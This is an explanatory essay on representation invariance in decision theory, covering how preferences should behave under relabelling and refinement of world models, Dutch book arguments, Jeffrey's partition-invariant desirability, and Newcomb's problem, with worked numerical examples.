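# Representation invariance: should preferences survive a change in how an agent describes the world?

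## Worlds, models and the ways to redescribe them

Representation invariance is a proposed requirement that an agent's preferences among its options stay the same when it exchanges one accurate description of its situation for another. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, values and choices ought to fit together. The agent, usually a person, deliberates and acts using a simplified world model, sometimes called an ontology, which is the set of states, objects and events in which it describes what may happen. Many models can fit the same situation. A hiker can divide tomorrow's weather into rain and no rain, or into dry, light rain and heavy rain, and she can measure the path in feet or in metres. It seems odd that switching between such descriptions could by itself give her a reason to stay at home, and some philosophers hold that it would be irrational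 to change one's preferences for that reason alone. Others doubt that anyone can fully meet the requirement, or think that a sensible person may sometimes break it.

### States, options and utilities

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in which someone planning a long walk must decide whether to take an umbrella.

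| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The columns are *states*, ways the world might be that the walker cannot control. An *event* is a set of states, such as "it rains" in a model with several grades of rain. The rows are her options, and each cell holds an *outcome*, the thing she ultimately cares about. A *probability* measures how confident she is that a state is the actual one. She has a *preference* for one option over another when she judges it more desirable. The numbers in the cells come from a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes she likes better. To get an option's expected utility, she multiplies each utility by the probability of its state and adds the results. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility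 of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it.

Replacing the utilities 5, 0 and 10 with 4, 2 and 8 keeps the outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the better choice changes from taking it to leaving it. The gaps between utilities therefore carry information, as well as their order.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to use gambles to measure the gaps between options in a person's preference ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. A person likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies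 three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok then gets 0.75 on a scale that puts Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 on a scale that puts them at 1 and 5. The second scale is u' = 4u + 1, where u is the first, and any scale of the form u' = a·u + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences. Utility is therefore fixed only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as temperature is in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

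So a traveller who reports 0, 0.75 and 1 on Monday and 1, 4 and 5 on Tuesday has not changed her mind about anything. Invariance has to be a claim about preferences, since the numbers may move freely within these limits. (In Richard Jeffrey's theory the freedom is wider still, because probabilities and utilities can shift together and leave every preference where it was.)

### Relabelling and refinement

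A relabelling is a one-to-one map π from the states of one model onto the states of another, so each old state gets its own new name. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, use the example of switching from feet to metres, which maps the world in which a person is 6 feet tall to the world in which the person is 1.83 metres tall. One can also relabel the objects in a model, for instance by replacing people's names with numbers, which changes the descriptions of the states to match.

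A refinement splits a state into several more detailed ones, as when "rain" becomes "light rain" and "heavy rain". A map c from the fine model back to the coarse one defines the refinement, with c(light rain) = rain, c(heavy rain) = rain and c(dry) = dry. The map is many-to-one and reaches every coarse state. Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides on how agents move between conceptual schemes, calls such a map a coarse-graining and treats refinement as its inverse. This direction is convenient because each fine state goes to exactly one coarse state, whereas a map the other way would have to choose between two fine states for "rain". Halpern and Koller get a well-defined map in the other direction by sending events to events. In their example, "colourful" goes to the set {red, blue, green}. The map must preserve "or" and "not", so that the logical relations among the old events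 still hold in the new model.

### What "accurate" has to mean

A change of model is a fair test of an agent's preferences only if it changes neither the situation nor what the agent knows about it. For the logical part of this requirement, Halpern and Koller call a map from the old model to the new one *faithful* if one event is contained in another exactly when its image is contained in the other's image. Suppose a commuter replaces two claims, "the bus is late" and "the bus is full", with the single claim "the bus service is bad". His new model cannot represent a bus that is late but half-empty. By adopting it, he has in effect accepted that lateness and crowding always go together, so if his preferences then change, he is responding to what he treats as new information.

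Probabilities have to match too. If an agent gave "colourful" a probability of 0.7, then the probabilities of red, blue and green must add up to 0.7. The 0.7 can be divided in infinitely many ways, so the coarse model does not determine the probabilities in the fine one. The agent has to use evidence or judgement to choose a division.

Armstrong also distinguishes refinement from what he calls improvement, in which the states stay the same and the agent adopts better probabilities for them. He thinks most changes of model are refinements followed by improvements, which makes real cases hard to judge. A hiker who starts to distinguish light from heavy rain, and also learns that heavy rain is more common than she thought, might well cancel her walk. This doesn't violate representation invariance, because the new information explains her change of plan. To establish a violation, one would have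 to show that the new categories alone changed her preference.

Formal conditions are not enough to show that a map from one model to another is a redescription. Halpern and Koller are willing to refine "colourful" into three colours, but they see no reason to demand the same answers when "red" becomes "sparrow", even though the structure of the two models might be identical. The new terms must also be about the same things as the old ones, which we can't establish by examining the map alone.

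### Four conditions on values

The transport condition governs relabelling. Let U be the utility function in the old labels and U' the one in the new. The condition is

U'(π(w)) = U(w),

so the value follows the renamed state. A carpenter who wants a shelf 6 feet long, and gives that state 10, must give 10 to the state "1.83 metres". He breaks the condition if he stays attached to the numeral and starts wanting a shelf 6 metres long. (The equation assumes that he keeps the same zero and unit. If he changes scale as well, a·U(w) + b on the right-hand side serves equally well.)

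The symmetry condition looks almost identical:

U(π(w)) = U(w).

The symmetry condition differs from the transport condition only by a missing prime, but it makes a different demand. Here π rearranges the states of a single model, and one fixed utility function must give a state and its rearranged counterpart the same value. Suppose Ann and Bob have one umbrella between them. Clara, Ann's friend, gives 3 to "Ann dry, Bob wet" and 1 to "Bob dry, Ann wet". If π swaps the two people, symmetry requires these values to be equal, so Clara's preferences violate it. She can still meet the transport condition without changing her preferences. If everyone starts calling Ann "Bob" and Bob "Ann", she need only give 3 to the state now written "Bob dry, Ann wet", since those words now describe the situation she has always preferred.

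Symmetry follows from transport if one adds that U' and U must be the same function, so that the agent applies its old table of values to the new labels. That addition needs its own defence, and it can be easy to miss in the phrase "representation invariance". *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism* (McFadzean, 2025), which lists the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, defines the phrase by the symmetry condition V(h) = V(π·h), where h is a history of the world and V is the agent's valuation. The paper limits this condition to relabellings that leave all predictions unchanged except those that use words such as "I" or "here", so it covers two perfect copies of one person more readily than Ann and Bob. Within that range, it still restricts what an agent may value, which the transport condition does not.

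The remaining conditions concern refinement. Under the inheritance condition, each fine state v takes the value of the coarse state it came from:

U'(v) = U(c(v)).

Under the averaging condition, which is the rule at the centre of Jeffrey's theory, the value of a coarse state w is the average of the values of the fine states inside it, weighted by how probable each of them is given w:

U(w) = Σ P(v | w) · U'(v).

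Suppose our hiker values rain at 4. She then divides it into light rain, which she values at 5, and heavy rain, which she values at 1. If it rains, she thinks the rain will be light with probability 0.75 and heavy with probability 0.25. The weighted average is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, so averaging holds. Inheritance fails, since it would require a value of 4 for both kinds of rain. The choice of scale makes no difference. Under u' = 4u + 1, for example, the three values become 17, 21 and 5, and the weighted average of 21 and 5 is 17.

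An agent that assigns 4 to both kinds of rain also satisfies averaging, so inheritance is the special case of averaging in which the added detail has no value of its own. The difference matters in practice when the hiker can learn or influence the detail. Suppose rain is certain and an afternoon indoors is worth 3.5 to her. Without further information she walks, for an expected value of 4. A radar picture that shows which kind of rain is coming would let her walk in light rain and stay in during heavy rain, which is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3.5 = 4.625. If she had inherited 4 for both kinds, she would walk whatever the radar showed, so she would have no reason to look at it.

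The average must be weighted by probability unless the hiker thinks the fine states are equally likely. The plain mean of 5 and 1 is 3, so a hiker who used it would stay indoors merely because she had drawn a distinction. If she then split light rain into drizzle and showers, worth 5 each, the plain mean would rise to about 3.67 and she would go out again. The weighted average stays at 4 throughout, because drizzle and showers share light rain's probability of 0.75.

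The coarse model's value of 4 for rain, however, depends on the 75 to 25 split, which can differ between options. If rain on the hill path is heavy with probability 0.6, then rain on that path is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, and she would do better indoors. A model that assigns 4 to "rain" on every path omits this difference between her options, so it is too coarse for this choice even if it is otherwise accurate.

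De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, values a state in a new model by mapping it back to the old model and using the old utility. De Blanc wants this map to depend on the structure of the two models and not on how their states are labelled. When the map is one-to-one, the method gives the transport condition. When the map sends several fine states, each with certainty, to one coarse state, the same method gives inheritance. The method is harmless when the new model only renames states, but when the new model refines them, it makes the value judgment that the added detail doesn't matter.

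### Coherence and what to want

Those who defend representation invariance as a condition of rationality usually mean that coherence requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside larger questions about appropriate desires and reasonable beliefs. Transitivity, the standard example, says that someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam should prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam, but it doesn't require her to like any of these cities. If she violates it, a series of trades that she finds acceptable one at a time can leave her with what she started with and less money.

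By this standard, transport and averaging are coherence requirements. An agent can carry any initial utilities over to new labels, and whatever values it gives light and heavy rain, it can value rain at their weighted average. Symmetry rules out Clara's partiality for Ann whatever else she prefers, so symmetry needs separate support, perhaps from ethics or an argument about what names can refer to. Inheritance is harder to classify because it has the form of a link between two models, yet it forbids the hiker to care how hard it rains if her first model didn't distinguish light rain from heavy. It would be strange if the order in which a person learned her concepts limited her desires in that way.

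Even the conditions that pass depend on a prior judgement about when two descriptions are of the same situation. For example, if someone turns down a certain $2,400 for a gamble and wins nothing, some decision theorists would describe her outcome as "$0 with regret" and let her rank it below an ordinary $0. But if agents may draw any distinction they like, almost any pattern of preference can be made coherent by a suitable description, and invariance rules out almost nothing. Some theorists therefore restrict which outcomes an agent may reasonably distinguish, and any such restriction is partly a view about what is worth caring about.

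## The argument that one situation must have one value

The case for treating invariance as a condition of rationality goes back to a short remark by Frank Ramsey. In "Truth and Probability" (1926) he set out rules for preferences among gambles and argued that anyone who follows them has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. He objected that someone who broke those laws would choose differently depending on "the precise form" in which his options were presented, which Ramsey thought absurd. He added that a cunning bettor could then get this person to accept a set of bets, now called a Dutch book, on which he loses whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the bettor only in passing, and there has since been much confusion about what he meant the bettor to show.

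Economists rely on the idea behind the remark whenever they analyse a shopper's budget, as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981). Suppose a shopper has an income of £100, bread costs £2 and cheese costs £5. If all three figures double, she can afford the same baskets as before, so economists conclude that she will buy the same one. Arrow borrowed the logicians' word *extensionality* for the general rule that a choice depends on the set of available options, not on how anyone describes it. He called it an element of rationality "so elementary that we hardly notice it".

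In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called the rule *invariance* and compared it with the other assumptions behind expected utility theory. One of these is cancellation, the rule that a state that gives the same result under two options should not affect the choice between them. Many theorists have abandoned cancellation because of counterexamples by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg. Others have given up transitivity, for example to allow for regret. These revised theories have kept invariance and dominance, the rule that one should take an option that is better in some state and at least as good in all the others. Tversky and Kahneman ranked invariance highest and remarked that theorists usually assume it, without stating it, when they specify the options.

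Invariance comes in early because the other axioms presuppose that each option has one place in a person's ranking, however it is described. Transitivity, for example, concerns her ranking of A, B and C. If she ranks A above B under one description and B above A under another, there is no single ranking for transitivity to apply to.

Tversky and Kahneman also added a qualification that will matter later. Their principle covers descriptions that the chooser "upon reflection, would view" as descriptions of the same problem, and it requires the same choice even if she never does reflect. (They found that people often break the principle, and they took this as a fact about people that leaves the norm standing.)

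### A certain loss of 0.20

Suppose a hiker trades tickets that pay £1 if a claim about the coming weekend is true and nothing if it is false. Ticket A is labelled "at least one day will be dry", and ticket B is labelled "it will not rain on both days". A dry day is a day without rain, so the two tickets always pay the same amount. But the hiker thinks £0.60 is a fair price for A and £0.40 is a fair price for B, and she will buy or sell at those prices. Ramsey's bettor sells her A for £0.60 and buys B from her for £0.40.

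| | At least one dry day | Rain on both days |
|---|---|---|
| She buys A for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| She sells B for 0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The payouts cancel, and she loses the difference between the two prices. If the tickets pay S instead of 1, and she buys at p and sells at q per unit of payout, she loses S(p − q), so the bettor can increase her loss by raising S. She loses money because she will pay more for the ticket under one description than she asks for it under the other. A buying price of 0.40 and a selling price of 0.60 for the same ticket, like the prices any dealer sets, would be harmless.

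The bettor has looked at her prices and has no special knowledge of the weather. *Safeguards of a disunified mind* (Rabinowicz, 2014) describes arguments of this kind as ones in which the bookie who exploits an agent does not know more than she does. Without that condition the loss would prove little, since anyone can lose money to a person with better information.

Ramsey wanted to defend all the laws of probability, which requires letting the bettor combine tickets. In an example from Skyrms's *Coherence*, a bookie considers three contracts that each pay a pound of gold. He assigns a value of one ounce to the contract that pays if the horse Stewball wins, one ounce to the contract that pays if Molly wins, and four ounces to the contract that pays if either wins. A customer can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces in total, sell him the combined one for four, and keep two ounces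 whichever horse wins.

This version also assumes that two contracts held together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, gives a case where this assumption fails. A man with $2 would like a $6 cab ride but can fall back on a $1 bus. He will risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a 6, and he will take the same bet on a 5. He won't take both, because if he loses both he must walk home. The pair is therefore worth less to him than the sum of the bets' separate dollar values. But he can also turn down a single $2 bet on "5 or 6", which is equivalent to the pair, so he need not value the same thing in two ways. Skyrms responds by stating the payoffs in utility, which takes the walk home into account, but concedes that critics may then turn to utility theory itself. Representation invariance doesn't depend on how that dispute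 ends, because we can see that the hiker has put two different prices on one ticket without a rule for adding values.

### A divided mind

The trades expose a conflict among the hiker's own preferences that existed before she met the bettor. She thought the price of each trade was fair, so it is not obvious what is wrong with her loss from her own point of view. She values the ticket at both 0.60 and 0.40. If she reasoned consistently from those two judgements, she would have to regard 0.60 and 0.40 as equally good, and she would have lost nothing she cares about. Her result counts as a loss only because she also prefers more money to less.

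Skyrms and Armendt base their reading of Ramsey on the idea that one situation must have one value. Skyrms calls the cunning bettor "a dramatic device" and treats the Dutch book as a symptom of a deeper incoherence. Armendt calls the underlying fault *divided-mind inconsistency*, which means giving "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing" at the same time. He doesn't derive the norm against it from the advice to pursue one's goals effectively, because the norm concerns how a person should specify those goals in the first place. He doubts that a more secure principle could be found to support it. Other considerations can still outweigh the norm, such as a large reward for being inconsistent. A violation is a flaw in the agent's set of judgements, but it doesn't make her foolish or blameworthy. The flaw may be slight, or understandable in a complicated situation.

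The argument applies only to valuations held at the same time. If the hiker pays 0.60 for ticket A on Monday, hears a gloomy forecast and sells it for 0.40 on Tuesday, she loses the same 0.20 but has done nothing irrational. An agent that replaces its world model may likewise have one valuation before the change and a different one afterwards, without ever holding both together. The argument applies to such an agent most clearly when it can foresee the change, and a change that nobody foresaw would need a different argument. Suppose the hiker knows on Monday that by Tuesday she will have switched to the wording on ticket B and will sell for 0.40, although she expects to learn nothing about the weather in between. If she pays 0.60 anyway, her plan for the two days already contains both prices. Skyrms reports a related argument by David Lewis, in which a bettor exploits someone whose known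 rule for revising beliefs conflicts with the odds she accepts today.

### Refusing to trade

An agent can avoid every Dutch book by declining to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she may have no reason to expect a clever bookie, and that prices which expose her to a sure loss also expose her to a sure gain. If the hiker sells A for 0.60 and buys B for 0.40, she is certain to gain 0.20. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". If exposure to a sure loss were enough reason to reject her prices, it is hard to see why exposure to a sure gain wouldn't be a reason to keep them. Hájek restores the asymmetry between loss and gain by supposing that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones, but an agent who never bets is still safe.

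These points defeat the argument if it is a warning about losing money. They are much weaker against the divided-mind reading, because the sure gain and the sure loss come from the same pair of conflicting prices. The conflict also remains without a bettor. Suppose a friend offers the hiker a choice of presents, either a weekend ticket or 0.50 in cash. She takes the ticket if it is worded as in A, but the cash if it is worded as in B. She has no series of trades to refuse and nobody is trying to exploit her, yet her decision depends on which of two equivalent sentences her friend wrote down. Ramsey called this dependence absurd before he mentioned any loss.

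Refusing the bettor's package also does less to defend the hiker's separate prices for A and B than it seems to. If she refuses because she sees that A and B are the same ticket, she is already treating them as one thing and no longer acting on those prices. If she doesn't see this, she has no particular reason to refuse.

### Which price should she keep?

The argument does not settle whether the hiker should value the ticket at 0.60 or 0.40. She would be equally safe from the bettor at 0.50 or 0.93. Consistency may also cost her money. If the weather records support a price of 0.40, she now overpays only when she sees the wording on ticket A. If she resolves the conflict by using 0.60 for every wording, she will overpay every time.

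All this is true of consistency requirements in general. A person who believes both that the shop is open and that it is closed has made a mistake, but she can't work out from logic alone which belief to drop. She has to look at the door, just as the hiker has to look at the weather records. If the value of the options depends on taste and not on probability, the hiker has to think about what she wants. The conflict gives her a reason to reconsider both valuations, and she may end up with a third.

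The argument supports the transport condition, since U'(π(w)) and U(w) are two values for the same state. It does not support the symmetry condition, because a ticket that keeps Ann dry and a ticket that keeps Bob dry are different goods. Clara can keep paying more for the first without the bettor being able to exploit her.

### Equivalences that the agent has not noticed

The hardest objection concerns agents who don't know that two descriptions describe the same situation. When *Adam Bede* came out in 1859, few of its readers knew that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans. Suppose one of these readers would pay 0.60 for a ticket on "George Eliot will publish another novel next year" and would sell a ticket on "Mary Ann Evans will publish another novel next year" for 0.40. She is certain to lose 0.20, just like the hiker. But as far as she knows, Eliot might publish and Evans might not, in which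 case she would gain 0.80. It would be harsh to call her irrational when she just doesn't know that Eliot is Evans. A bettor who set out to exploit her would have to know this, which violates the condition that he knows no more than she does.

In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes a test that separates the two cases. An agent is incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The reader might win if one interprets "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" as names of two different people. But once "dry" is spelled out as "without rain", the hiker loses however one interprets "it rains on Saturday" and "it rains on Sunday", as long as "not" and "and" keep their meanings.

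Skyrms draws the boundary in much the same place. He grants that belief in general is not extensional, since a person can believe something of George Eliot that she doesn't believe of Mary Ann Evans. But he argues that degrees of belief should respect the equivalence of two descriptions of one bet, because that equivalence follows immediately from the logic of "not", "and" and "or". This is fair for the hiker's two sentences. But a truth table for a claim with 30 components has 2³⁰ rows, more than a billion, and at that size an equivalence may follow from elementary logic without being immediate to the person setting a price.

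One remedy would be to translate every description into a standard form before valuing it. Tversky and Kahneman call such a form a canonical representation, and they note that vision produces one automatically. For example, we see a white plate as round and white even from an angle in dim light. Our minds don't do this for the options we choose between, though a careful person can do it by hand in simple cases, such as by writing all her risks as one table of amounts and probabilities. No mechanical method could do it for every description. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is no general procedure for deciding whether a sentence is a logical truth. A method that gave all equivalent sentences the same standard form would provide such a procedure, because we could compare any sentence's form with that of an obvious logical truth.

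Care alone is therefore not enough for full compliance. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is even. If the digit is even, the ticket is equivalent to one that pays 1 regardless, so strict invariance values it at 1. If the digit is odd, the value is 0. A price of 0.50 is wrong in either case, and a bettor who knew the digit could profit from it with certainty. Yet 0.50 is the price that an ordinary person's evidence supports. The encyclopedia makes the same point about logical truths and adds that someone forced to bet might do better to announce 0 or 1, because a lucky guess avoids the loss that any price in between guarantees. A sure loss in such cases does not show that the person's values are confused.

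Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, work out in detail what it means for an agent not to connect two descriptions. Most decision theories start from a given set of states, but theirs starts from choices written as short programs, such as "if the economy will be strong next year, buy shares, otherwise buy bonds", and constructs the states from the agent's preferences among the programs. The condition after "if" is a piece of text, which they call a test. If the agent doesn't see that two tests are equivalent, the construction can include states in which one is true and the other false. For the reader of 1859, it would include a state in which Eliot publishes and Evans does not. Given those states, her two tickets are different options, and she can price them differently without breaking any of the axioms.

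Blume and colleagues represent an agent who does see the connection by adding a "theory", a set of claims that the agent treats as true in every state. If the reader's theory includes "Eliot publishes if and only if Evans does", the odd state is ruled out. The two tickets then pay the same in every remaining state, so for her they are the same option and must have the same value. Blume and colleagues also allow states in which a claim and its negation are both true, or neither is, to represent agents who miss purely logical connections.

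So invariance is a strict requirement when an agent recognises that two descriptions pick out the same option. This is weaker than the claim that one situation must have one value, but it still means that the reader can't keep both of her prices once she learns who George Eliot is, and that the hiker can't defend herself by saying she had always thought of ticket B as the cheap one. As Tversky and Kahneman word it, the requirement is broader, because it also covers equivalences that the agent would accept on reflection but hasn't thought about. That seems right for the hiker, who needs only one short step of logic and has everything required to take it. It seems less reasonable the more reflection is needed, though there is probably no sharp cutoff. Armendt's distinction between flawed judgements and a flawed agent makes it possible to call a very well hidden inconsistency a defect in a person's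 valuations without blaming her for it.

When an agent changes its world model, whether this argument applies depends largely on whether the agent has a map from the old model to the new. A carpenter who converts his plans from feet to metres has such a map, so he recognises each equivalence, and the conversion gives him no reason to change which shelves he prefers. An agent that acquires a new model without any account of how its terms relate to the old ones recognises no equivalences between them, so it could value the same situation quite differently in each model without violating anything this argument establishes.

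## Jeffrey's theory: value that does not depend on how possibilities are divided

The hiker with the two weekend tickets got into trouble by putting different prices on two equivalent sentences. An agent cannot do this in the theory Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey attaches values to propositions, and philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The sentences on the two tickets are true in exactly the same worlds, so they express the same proposition, and relabelling it does not change its value. The theory is also partition invariant, meaning that an option has the same value however one divides up the ways it might turn out.

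The theory describes an ideal agent who recognizes every equivalence. Partition invariance is the interesting part, because many other decision theories lack it even when they assume such an agent.

### Acts, weather and results as propositions

In the umbrella example, the walker had probabilities for states, utilities for outcomes and preferences among acts. Jeffrey treats states, acts and outcomes all as propositions, such as "it rains", "I take the umbrella" and "I get home dry". The agent has a probability P and a desirability Des for every proposition she considers possible. She prefers one proposition to another if she would rather learn that it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acts differ from other propositions only in their content, since they are the ones she has the power to make true.

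Let B₁, B₂ and so on be a partition, which is a set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold. Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of a proposition A is

Des(A) = Σ P(Bᵢ | A) · Des(A and Bᵢ).

This is the averaging condition, with each probability conditional on A. The formula uses the value of each possibility together with the act, because rain can be worth less on one path than on another.

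Desirability appears on both sides of Jeffrey's formula. In most versions of expected utility theory, the right-hand side contains the utilities of final outcomes, so someone has to decide which outcomes are final. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require this. The hiker can judge the desirability of "I walk and it rains" directly, or she can work it out from what might happen in the rain. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Desirability* that the theory doesn't even require fully specific propositions to exist.

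Some philosophers object that Jeffrey's theory assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts. An agent who gives a probability to "I take the umbrella" seems to be predicting her choice as an observer would, when her task is to make it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities have no sensible interpretation, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

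### One walk divided in two ways

Suppose the hiker is considering the proposition "I take the hill path", and cares about the weather and whether the café at the top is open. The table gives the probability of each combination of weather and café status if she takes the path, and how desirable that combination is to her.

| | Café open | Café closed |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | probability 0.1, desirability 4 | probability 0.3, desirability 0 |
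| Dry | probability 0.4, desirability 10 | probability 0.2, desirability 7 |

If she divides the walk by weather, rain has a probability of 0.4, and walking in the rain is worth (0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.4 = 1. Dry weather has a probability of 0.6, and a dry walk is worth (0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 7) / 0.6 = 9. The path is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.8.

If she divides it by whether the café is open instead, each case has a probability of 0.5. A walk with the café open is worth (0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 10) / 0.5 = 8.8, and a walk with it closed is worth (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 7) / 0.5 = 2.8. The path is again worth 0.5 × 8.8 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 5.8.

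The proof that this always happens is short. Take any two partitions, with members Bᵢ and Cⱼ. Apply the formula to A using the first partition, and then apply it to each "A and Bᵢ" using the second:

Des(A) = Σᵢ P(Bᵢ | A) · Des(A and Bᵢ)

= Σᵢ P(Bᵢ | A) · Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | A and Bᵢ) · Des(A and Bᵢ and Cⱼ)

= Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Bᵢ and Cⱼ | A) · Des(A and Bᵢ and Cⱼ).

The last step multiplies two probabilities by the ordinary rule. Someone who begins with the Cⱼ and then brings in the Bᵢ arrives at the same terms in a different order, so the total is the same. (Combinations with probability zero drop out.)

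The proof assumes that the hiker's desirabilities already satisfy Jeffrey's formula. If she guessed that the hill path in the rain is worth 3, dividing by weather would give 6.6, while dividing by café would still give 5.8. This mismatch would mean that her numbers violate the formula somewhere, and she would have to find out where.

### Joyce's argument that every theory needs this property

Joyce (2000) argues in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that any reasonable theory of rational choice must be partition invariant. He starts from the decisions people actually face. The hiker might describe a possible result of her walk as "wet, but the café was open", leaving out whether she catches a cold or meets a friend. Joyce says that Leonard Savage's formula is reliable only when the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about, so it does not suit her problem. A partition-invariant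 formula gives the same answer at her level of detail as it would at any finer level, so she can apply it to the description she has.

I think this is a good reason to want the property, but it guarantees the hiker less than it may seem to. To put the right value on "wet, but the café was open", she would have to average correctly over possibilities involving colds and friends that she hasn't thought about.

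 Invariance guarantees that a correct coarse value exists and leaves her to estimate it.

Joyce also claims that any partition-invariant theory of utility must have Jeffrey's form. That follows from his definition of partition invariance, which already contains the probability-weighted average. If the term means only that an option's value doesn't depend on the division, the claim is too strong. A hiker who values every plan at its worst possible result, for example, gives the hill path 0 whether she divides by weather or by café, because it might rain with the café closed. Jeffrey's Averaging axiom rules out her valuation. Under the axiom, if two incompatible propositions differ in desirability, the proposition that one or the other is true must lie strictly between them, but she ranks it equal to the worse one.

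The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives another argument for invariance. If different acts have the highest expected utility under different accurate divisions of the possibilities, then having the highest expected utility under some accurate division can't be what makes an act the right choice, because too many acts would qualify.

### Newcomb's problem under two partitions

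Causal decision theory has this problem. Its supporters developed it in response to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. Suppose she thinks he is right with probability 0.9, whichever choice she makes.

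Jeffrey originally advised agents to choose the act with the highest desirability. If utility is measured in thousands of dollars, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,001 = 101, so by this rule she should take one. Causal decision theorists object that her choice can't affect what is already in the box, and that taking both gains her an extra $1,000 either way.

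David Lewis therefore considered a formula that weights each state by its plain probability, without assuming the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ) · U(A and Sᵢ).

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each prediction.

| States used | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| What he predicted (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500 | 0.5 × 1,001 + 0.5 × 1 = 501 |
| Whether he is right (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,001 = 101 |

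Both rows describe the situation accurately, but they lead to different choices. The lower row gives the wrong result because whether the predictor is right depends partly on what the agent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis noted that if each state groups together worlds of equal utility, every act gets the same expected utility, so the formula cannot rank them. He avoided such results by allowing only partitions into *dependency hypotheses*, claims about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. "The million is in the box" counts as one here because it settles what each choice would bring her.

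Howard Sobel used possible worlds as his standard partition. His basic formula weights the utility of each world by the probability that it would be actual if the agent performed the act. He proved that some coarser calculations agree with this one if the utilities are specified suitably, but the partition into worlds remains the standard they have to match. Joyce cites Lewis and Sobel as possibly willing to accept partition dependence, and thinks that causal decision theorists can do better.

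His own version replaces P(Bᵢ | A) with P_A(Bᵢ), the probability of Bᵢ on the supposition that the agent were to perform A. To get P_A, one takes the probability of each world in which she doesn't perform A and moves it to the nearest worlds in which she does, with causal relations determining which worlds count as near. The value of an act is then

U(A) = Σ P_A(Bᵢ) · U(A and Bᵢ),

where U(A and Bᵢ) is itself an average over the worlds in which Bᵢ holds, weighted by P_A. Since P_A obeys the laws of probability, the proof given above for Jeffrey's formula works here too.

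In Newcomb's problem, supposing that the agent takes both boxes does not change their contents. The predictor would then be right only if he had predicted two boxes, which has a probability of 0.5. Under the division into "right" and "wrong", taking both boxes is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,001 = 501, and taking one is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500. The division by prediction gives the same values.

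The agent still needs to make a causal judgement. Lewis's agent makes it when she selects her states, and Joyce's makes it when she works out P_A. Neither version helps someone who can't say what her act would leave unchanged, but in Joyce's, no later choice of categories can alter the judgement once she has made it. Joyce concludes that evidential and causal theorists can share Jeffrey's account of value and disagree only about which kind of supposition to use in evaluating acts. Partition invariance therefore doesn't settle how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

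### What Bolker's theorem assumes

So far the hiker's probabilities and desirabilities have been taken as given. Many decision theorists want to derive such numbers from preferences, using a representation theorem. According to a theorem of this kind, anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks options as if by calculating with a probability function and a utility function. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved one for Jeffrey's theory. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) explains the theorem and compares Jeffrey's model with the classical ones.

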